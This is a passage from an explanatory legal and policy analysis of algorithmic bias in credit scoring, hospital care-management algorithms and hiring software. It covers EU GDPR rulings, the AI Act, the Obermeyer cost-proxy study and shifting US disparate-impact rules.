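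These conditions resemble the American definition of a sound scoring system, and they also let the company define default and set the cut-off. The address rule blocks only the crudest proxy, since a developer can satisfy it by adding one other relevant variable. The German court also doubted that Section 31 could authorise SCHUFA's work, because it regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but held that any national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. It did not specify how to measure those effects.

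### What explanation a borrower can demand

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

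An Austrian court asked what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK about her credit score. The court's expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each factor, and the ranges of answers that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company's information was true.

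The CJEU confirmed that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation, but its requirements differed from the expert's list. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the profile it sent to the phone company differed from the one it had described to CK.

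The CJEU suggested that it might be enough of an explanation to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This can miss overlapping problems, as can the method of changing one fact at a time for American adverse action notices. The court did not require any particular method, so the company still chooses which changes to test.

A company can't refuse to explain a credit score simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A judge who has seen the formula could still decide not to disclose it to the applicant.

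### Creditworthiness checks under the Consumer Credit Directive

The GDPR restricts how lenders make automated decisions but has no specific rules on what makes someone creditworthy. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, goes further. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers that the 2008 directive left out. Mortgages have their own directive.

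Article 18 requires the lender to carry out a thorough check before granting credit. The check must be done in the borrower's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt, and the lender may grant credit only if the result indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. This narrows the choice of target variable. Upstart's model also predicted early repayment, which does not indicate that a borrower will have difficulty repaying, so a European lender could hardly present such a prediction as part of this check. But the Directive does not fix the number of missed payments that counts as failure. EU capital rules for banks generally use 90 days, but those rules are for calculating a bank's reserves against losses, not for deciding on loans.

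The Directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about the borrower's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as much of it as the loan justifies. Lenders may not use the GDPR's "special categories" of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, or information from social networks. The default rate at an applicant's college, which Earnest used in its American student loans, would be difficult to justify under the Directive because it describes other people's finances. Regulation B has no comparable limit on where a variable comes from.

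If the check involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for human intervention. She has the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, to give her own view, and to request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her that it used automated processing and that she has these rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Directive doesn't require the decision to be solely automated for these rights to apply. So a borrower refused by the bank that checks payslips would have them, even though the bank's staff made the final decision.

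The bank may still have to explain a score that it bought and doesn't understand. It would need the scoring company's cooperation, so the contract between them is important. Human review also gives groups limited protection. An employee can correct a mistake about one applicant's income, but will rarely notice that the model overestimates the risk of lending to women.

A directive works through national law, so member states had to adopt their own laws by November 20, 2025 and apply them a year later. France adopted its law by ordinance in September 2025. If a government is late, a borrower generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private lender, so her protection depends on the country she lives in.

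### Which systems the AI Act covers

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which are systems in listed categories that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. It also includes systems for recruiting and managing workers, deciding on public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

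A system must count as AI to come under the Act. The definition requires it to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. A scorecard whose points a credit manager chose by hand would probably fall outside the Act, while a model that learned its weights from past loans is more likely to be covered. It is unclear whether the Act covers simple statistical scorecards.

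The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories in May 2026. They tie the credit category to "essential" services, which include bank accounts and mortgages but not premium credit cards, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's *Essential Services* gives consumer credit and mortgages as examples of covered loans, and excludes lending for investment in securities. It also excludes systems that value collateral, monitor existing loans, or sort customers for marketing, provided they play no part in the credit assessment. The marketing exclusion could matter a lot, because a lender can keep a group out by never showing its members an offer.

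The credit category has an exemption for systems that detect financial fraud. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that, under the draft, fraud detection must be the system's main intended purpose, so a lender could not avoid the Act by adding a fraud check to its credit score. The exemption doesn't extend to public benefits. Dutch cities have tried to use systems that flag benefit applications for fraud investigation, and the Commission treats such systems as high-risk even when an official reviews each case.

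The guidelines are not binding and cover only classification. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on complying with the duties is to follow. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

### What the Act will require

Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The table lists the main ones and the choices they leave to the developer.

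| Duty | What the developer must do | What it can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; test against measures and thresholds set in advance | The measures and thresholds |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data; examine them for possible bias and act on it | How to measure bias and how much to accept |
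| Documentation (Article 11) | Record the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system optimises | The target and the design |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system to record events automatically | Many details of the record |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a trained person understand the system's limits and override its output | When a person should step in |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions | The level and, largely, the measure |

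The duty on data is the most relevant to the problems in credit scoring. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 10* requires developers to manage "the relevant design choices" and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A developer would have to explain why 60 days of missed payments is a reasonable stand-in for a bad borrower, and to identify gaps in the data, such as the missing repayment records of refused applicants. Article 10 places special emphasis on systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, such as a credit score that a lender retrains.

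The AI Act is binding, unlike the American guidance on model risk management, and breaches can lead to fines. It also requires documentation of a system's accuracy for particular groups, which the American guidance does not.

The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If it uses a system for credit scoring or for pricing life or health insurance, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed and what the deployer will do if that happens. The deployer must send the results to the supervisory authority, but it doesn't need approval to use the system. Most private companies don't have to make this assessment for other high-risk systems.

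The split between scoring companies and lenders causes problems here too. In one of the Commission's examples, the deployer is a credit agency that passes its scores to third parties. If SCHUFA is also a deployer under the Act, it would have to assess the effects on borrowers' rights, even though the bank chooses the cut-off and SCHUFA may not know who is refused. A bank that builds its own score would have to consider the whole process.

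### The delay to December 2027

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. The legislators said the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that are to enforce the Act were late. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the Commission had proposed to link the start to the availability of standards, with December 2, 2027 as the latest possible date. Parliament and the Council preferred a fixed date, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing.

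Many existing scores may stay exempt for longer. A system already on the market before that date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly, so a private lender could launch a score in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the new requirements. Developers and deployers of public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

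Most lenders, however, retrain their models from time to time. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which generally means a change the developer did not plan for in its initial compliance assessment. A score launched before the deadline may never have had such an assessment, so it is unclear how much retraining is allowed. A lender might keep an old model because replacing it with a fairer one would trigger the full set of duties.

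### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing a credit score for ethnic bias requires some data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally prohibits using, with limited exceptions. The original AI Act created an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The exception in Article 4a has applied since the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, so developers can begin testing before the other duties apply.

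The developer must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough to correct the bias. It must use strong privacy protections, control who has access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but the legislators restored the requirement of "strict necessity", according to the law firm Cooley.

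Other parties also may not receive or access the data. That could rule out an outside monitor like Upstart's, so a European lender might have to run the tests itself and show an auditor only the results. Developers face fewer obstacles when testing for bias by sex or age, because neither is a special category under the GDPR.

Under the Consumer Credit Directive and Article 4a together, a lender may not use ethnicity to assess an applicant, but may use it under these conditions to check whether the assessment is biased. American lenders have had to argue for this distinction.

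Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) stresses that permission to test for bias does not create a duty to do so. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias from December 2027. The extension of the permission to deployers and other systems expressly creates no obligation, so a bank that buys a score can choose not to investigate how it affects different ethnic groups among the bank's customers.

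### Who decides what counts as fair

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to look for bias that is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's rights, and to take "appropriate" measures against it. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a limit on disparity, so developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same score. For example, a perfectly accurate model that approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another has no gap in error rates, but its adverse impact ratio is only 0.67.

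The developer will make this choice first, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. Among the Annex III categories, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body, so the developer of a credit score certifies its own compliance. This gives the developer a lot of freedom. In experiments by Simson and colleagues, the same model could look unfair on one test and perfectly fair on another. The developer has to document and justify its measures, which makes its use of this freedom easier to detect.

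Technical standards could narrow developers' choice of measures and limits. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Few companies would want to give up this protection, so a committee that chose error rates over approval rates would in effect be making policy for lenders across the EU. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even a good standard might only list suitable measures and leave each developer to set the limits.

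Courts can fill part of the gap through discrimination law, which already applies. EU directives from 2000 and 2004 ban indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin and by sex in access to goods and services, including credit. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove there was none. These rules put European lenders closer to the duty to search that Black and colleagues proposed, because it is hard to show that a score is necessary without looking for a fairer one. But the directives contain no numerical threshold and no rule on how much accuracy a lender must give up, the question that divided Upstart and its monitor.

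The Consumer Credit Directive also bans discrimination in consumer credit on further grounds, including age and disability, but lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A score that gives older applicants fewer points may therefore be legal, whereas Regulation B forbids this for applicants aged 62 or over.

A refused applicant can rarely start such a case alone, because she sees only her own result. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act lets national equality bodies obtain documentation created under the Act from the supervisory authority when they need it for their work. Once developers have to record how accurate their scores are for different groups, an equality body could use those records to show that a group is at a disadvantage.

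## The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals had nothing like these credit rules when they began using software to choose patients for extra care. Developers decided what the software should predict and how to test it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used systems and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The disparity arose because the developer had chosen the cost of a patient's care as the target variable. Outsiders can rarely trace a disparity in a commercial product to one choice, but these researchers could because they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, as well as the patients' later health records.

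### What the score was for

Many hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for patients with complex health problems. Patients who join get help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so a hospital wants to offer places to the patients who would benefit most. It can't observe that benefit in advance, so it assumes the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and uses a model to predict who they are. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

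The researchers worked with a large academic hospital. Its software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent their doctors information about them and asked whether they should join.

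The model predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and the developer had good reasons for this choice. The programmes are partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients seem to offer the largest savings. Insurance claims record costs precisely, while health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Sicker people also cost more on average, so cost looked like a good stand-in for need. The choice was also standard in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

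### How accurate predictions understated need

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared their scores with their health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy at any given score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

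The explanation is that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

Suppose a hospital selects everyone whose care it expects to cost at least $9,000. The costs below are invented, but the $1,800 gap is close to the one in the study.

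| Chronic conditions | Cost for a white patient | Cost for a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $8,200 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $10,200 |

A Black patient needs five conditions to get a place that a white patient gets with four. This happens even if the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly. It can also happen when the model isn't given anyone's race, because a patient's past claims already reflect how much care she received. In the study, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

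Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap in spending. The researchers suggest other causes, based on earlier work. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, some doctors treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have reason to distrust the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. The study doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

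### The checks it would have passed

A ban on using race would have changed nothing, because the developer had already left race out. A ban on using past spending might have helped, since two patients with identical diagnoses would be more likely to get the same score. But few people would think of it as a proxy for race. Past spending would also pass the Federal Reserve's proxy test, because it surely predicts future spending within a single racial group.

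The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an accuracy check would have been reassuring. Among patients with the median score, actual costs the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. A bank validates a credit score in much the same way, by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, but this comparison can't reveal that the recorded outcome is the wrong one to predict.

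The adverse impact ratio would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the hospital's software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. They should have received an even larger share of the places because they were sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. Someone applying the four-fifths rule might have missed this and concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. A fair test would compare equally ill patients, just as courts in credit disputes compare qualified applicants. The hospital would need a measure of illness that didn't depend on cost to do this.

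Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black. Doctors also received no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile, so they had less opportunity to notice someone whose score was far too low.

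Human review can make more of a difference when staff check the cases that software does not approve. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. These figures don't show whether the AI treated any group worse than another.

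A rule requiring explanations would not have helped much either. Unlike refused borrowers, these patients had not applied for anything, and many did not know that a score existed.

General law did apply. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act and section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibited racial discrimination in federally funded health care. The health department's Title VI regulations also covered disparate impact at the time, so the department could in principle have acted against a hospital that used the score. Patients could not have sued under those regulations, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't enforce them. Neither law specifically required hospitals to compare how ill Black and white patients were at the same score, so the department would first have needed someone to discover the problem.

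### What other targets would have done

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, repeating this until the next pair were equally ill.

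The 46.5% figure shows how badly the score ranked patients by need, but a hospital should not expect to reach it with a better model. The simulation used conditions that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black ones, leaving very ill white patients below the threshold, so the result differs from what a hospital would get by ranking everyone by illness.

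The researchers' second experiment is a better guide. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

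| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients almost doubled between the first model and the last, while the other columns changed much less. The model trained on chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for nearly as much avoidable cost as those selected by the total-cost model. As in the research on tax audits, changing the target reduced a disparity without new data about the people being scored.

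The company that made the algorithm had no part in the study, but after the researchers contacted it, it repeated the analysis on its national data, which covered 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They were still working on an improved version for release when the study was published, so these numbers don't show what happened to patients afterwards.

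### Is cost a legitimate target?

A hospital or insurer could reply that it wanted to control spending, and that the algorithm did what it was supposed to do. The patients in the study were on contracts that gave the hospital a financial interest in their costs. Predicting chronic conditions instead would also have made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest would have accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

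This argument works for a score used to set a budget. It is weaker for choosing patients, because care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. So even a hospital interested only in money should prefer to predict avoidable costs. In the experiment, the model that did this was better than the total-cost model at finding avoidable costs, and it selected about 50% more Black patients. It looks like a clear case of a less discriminatory alternative, at least on this hospital's data.

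Another objection is that records of illness are biased too. A chronic condition appears in the data only if someone has diagnosed it. Black patients in the study were sicker than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so some of their conditions probably went unrecorded. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one, and a model trained on diagnoses would still understate Black patients' needs, though less than one trained on costs.

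Avoidable costs may have the opposite bias, because people who can't easily see a doctor may go to an emergency room instead. Black patients made nearly twice as many emergency visits. A developer therefore can't find a perfectly neutral target, but can check a score against several measures of health with different weaknesses, as the researchers did with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure.

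The programme also may not help the sickest patients most. Someone with early diabetes might gain more from regular calls with a nurse than someone with advanced heart failure. To find out, a hospital would have to estimate how much the programme helps different patients, perhaps by running a trial. None of the three targets in the experiment measures this benefit.

The 2026 paper *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic hospital. The company's own analysis suggests the problem extended beyond that hospital. Other companies' algorithms might behave differently, but any that predict total cost could have the same problem wherever hospitals spend less on equally ill Black patients.

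### Federal disclosure rules

The health department introduced two relevant rules in 2024. The first came from its health technology office, ONC, which certifies software for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The rule (ONC 2024) set new requirements for "decision support interventions", which include predictive tools.

From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, according to Nonalgorithmic. These included who built and paid for the tool, who it was meant for, its known risks, the data it was trained on, and how the developer had validated it. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks. Healthcare Dive lists the value a tool produces among the items users should be able to see.

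This label might have exposed the problem with the care management score, because a hospital employee who read that the score predicted cost could have asked why the hospital was using it to find the sickest patients. But the rule didn't require anyone to ask, or to choose a different target. The rule also applied only to certified software, so a score that a hospital bought separately and ran on insurance claims might have come without a label.

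ONC is now removing both requirements. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising another to "fully remove" the labels. The rule it finalised on October 26, 2026 cuts 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still removes the labels. Most of the changes take effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so developers still had to provide the labels in early December.

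ONC argued that clinicians rarely looked at the labels while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the department's nondiscrimination rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of proven clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the change.

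Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not clinicians. The care management case supports this view. A doctor who sees one patient at a time would struggle to notice that a score is too low for Black patients in general, but a purchasing team can ask what the score predicts before the hospital uses it.

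Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's terms. The blog also notes that the FDA does not review many of these tools as medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

### The nondiscrimination rule

The health department issued that rule in May 2024 under section 1557. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that it prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and others covered by the rule must also take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI in patient care, according to the Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule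 to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. Unlike ONC's rule, this one puts the duty on the deployer.

A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds. The care management algorithm used age and sex, so this search should have found it. If the developer had removed those two variables, the search could have missed the algorithm, although it would still have predicted cost instead of illness. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied. The rule doesn't prescribe a test, so a hospital decides whether to compare costs, selection rates or illness.

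These provisions were still in force in late 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The health department's list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include § 92.210, the section on decision support tools.

The ban's current reach is less certain. Nobody designed the care management algorithm to disadvantage Black patients, so a case against a hospital would probably have to rely on disparate impact. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and the department deleted disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in July 2026. A hospital could therefore argue that Section 1557 now bans only intentional racial discrimination. The department may also be reluctant to bring such a case, even though ONC cited the nondiscrimination rule as a reason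 the labels were unnecessary.

### Whether hospitals test for bias

Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals in a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota.

Tools like the care management score may get even less attention. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 79% of hospitals that used predictive models used them to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. But hospitals were less likely to evaluate these models than models for clinical care.

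Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own tools. A hospital that buys its software may assume the supplier has tested it, but the supplier's national test can miss a problem that depends on how much that hospital spends on different patients.

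The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to the health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025). In 2024 it was 86% among hospitals in a larger system and 37% among independent ones (Becker's Hospital Review, *Are hospitals actually using AI?*). The survey behind the 44% figure predates both 2024 rules, so it can't show whether the rules led more hospitals to test for bias.

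Even the 44% may overstate how many hospitals would have found this problem, because a bias test can use the wrong outcome. A hospital that compared predicted and actual costs for Black and white patients could truthfully have reported that it tested the care management score for bias and found almost none.

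## Hiring software and New York City's audit law

Employers, unlike hospitals, have had an official test for disparities since 1978. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an employer should compare selection rates between groups and justify any procedure that produces a large gap. The guidelines contain much less about design, so the employer or its software vendor chooses what to predict, which data to train on and which variables to include. In 2023, New York City began requiring employers to publish a similar comparison for some automated tools.

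### The 1978 guidelines

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) apply to any procedure an employer uses as a basis for hiring, promotion or similar decisions, so they cover a machine-learning score as well as a written exam. They compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group, and expressly exclude discrimination by age and disability.

The four-fifths rule is the starting point, but it has exceptions in both directions. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.60, which fails the rule, but selecting two more women would have closed the gap, so the numbers are too small to show much. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, but federal agencies may still find adverse impact because chance can't explain a gap of 800 people.

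An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is expected to validate it, which means showing that it measures something important to the job. The guidelines accept three kinds of evidence:

- criterion-related: people with higher scores do better at important parts of the job
- content: the test is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist
- construct: the test measures a trait that matters in the job, such as attention to detail in a proofreader

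For a machine-learning score, the developer would usually need criterion-related evidence. This requires a measure of job performance, so the developer again faces the problem of choosing a target variable. Supervisors' ratings may reflect the supervisors' prejudices, and length of employment may be shorter for women if a workplace treats them badly. As with the hospital algorithm, accurate predictions of such a target could still be unfair.

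The guidelines are more specific than American credit rules about how to use a score. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking people by score, if ranking has a greater adverse impact. A cut-off should normally match what employers expect of an acceptable worker. Suppose everyone who scores above 60 can do the job well, but an employer with 500 applicants for 10 posts interviews only those above 90. The guidelines may allow this, because people with lower scores had little chance of getting the job, but the employer should consider how much the higher cut-off increases the adverse impact.

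An employer that conducts a validity study should also look for alternatives with less adverse impact. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with the smaller disparity. Black and colleagues cite this passage as a precedent for their proposed duty to search. The passage allows for small differences in validity but sets no threshold, so it would not have settled the dispute between Upstart and its monitor.

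These duties begin only when there is an adverse impact, so an employer whose ratios are high enough does not have to show that its software predicts anything. Federal agencies also usually ignore the separate steps of a hiring process if the final result shows no adverse impact. They could therefore overlook software that rejects too many women if interviewers later favoured the women who remained. Applicants can still sue over the software, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step.

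### Building software to pass the four-fifths rule

This arrangement gives developers a strong reason to aim for a ratio of 0.80. Above that ratio, their customers can usually avoid a validity study, which is expensive and needs data on how well the people hired did their jobs.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined the public statements of 18 companies that sold assessments such as games, questionnaires and video interviews. Some companies described building the four-fifths rule into development. The developer trains a model, compares selection rates across groups, removes variables that contribute to the gap and retrains the model. For example, a developer might find that a video assessment gives a ratio of 0.72 for Black candidates, drop a measure of speech that explains much of the gap, and get a ratio of 0.83 after retraining.

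This is a useful practice that finds the disparity before the software rejects anyone. It is much like Relman Colfax's search for a fairer model at Upstart.

But passing the test shows very little about the quality of a score. A lottery would pass it. A score could predict performance well for men and no better than chance for women. If the employer selects equal shares of both, the ratio is 1.00, but the employer rejects many of the best women and hires weaker ones. It may then conclude from the performance of the women it hired that women are worse at the job.

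A developer who treats 0.80 as the target may also stop there, even if an equally accurate model would reach 0.95. An employer that attracts different applicants, or interviews only the top 5%, may get a much lower ratio from the same software. A new version of a language model can even reverse the direction of the bias, as happened in the hiring experiments.

### The guidelines after the 2025 order

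On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that this includes dismissing lawsuits. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI and other selection software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

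The Justice Department went further in June 2026. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that an employer who fears liability for a statistical gap will make decisions based on race to close it. It gives the example of New Haven, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

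The Office of Legal Counsel accepts disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination. On its reading, selection procedures are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer only has to show that a procedure is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. It objects that validation is burdensome, and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone. A claimant would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and would lose if that were reasonably debatable. Upstart would have won its argument with the monitor under this standard, because both had reasonable grounds to disagree about the alternative's accuracy.

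A group of former agency leaders disputes the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that it relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in the New Haven case, and that the majority had already resolved the supposed conflict between the law's two theories of discrimination. They also object to the presumption that selection procedures are related to the job.

The presumption looks like the weakest part of the opinion. In 1989 the Supreme Court put the burden of persuasion on the claimant, and in 1991 Congress overrode that ruling and required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related and necessary. The opinion includes this history. The case for requiring an equally effective alternative is stronger but still debatable. Congress referred courts to the law as of the day before the 1989 ruling, and the wording about cost comes from a 1988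 opinion that lacked a majority.

Courts don't have to follow the opinion, but federal agencies have acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. The law firm NT Lakis expects the change to have little practical effect on private employers.

The EEOC's own withdrawal matters more to them. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue the final rule in November 2026, without public comment, and have it take effect in January 2027. By the autumn the proposal was under review at the White House. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records of selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. The difference probably reflects the agency's limited powers. EEOC (2026) says that under Title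 VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, it can make binding regulations only on procedure, records and reporting. Its advice on validation was therefore always guidance.

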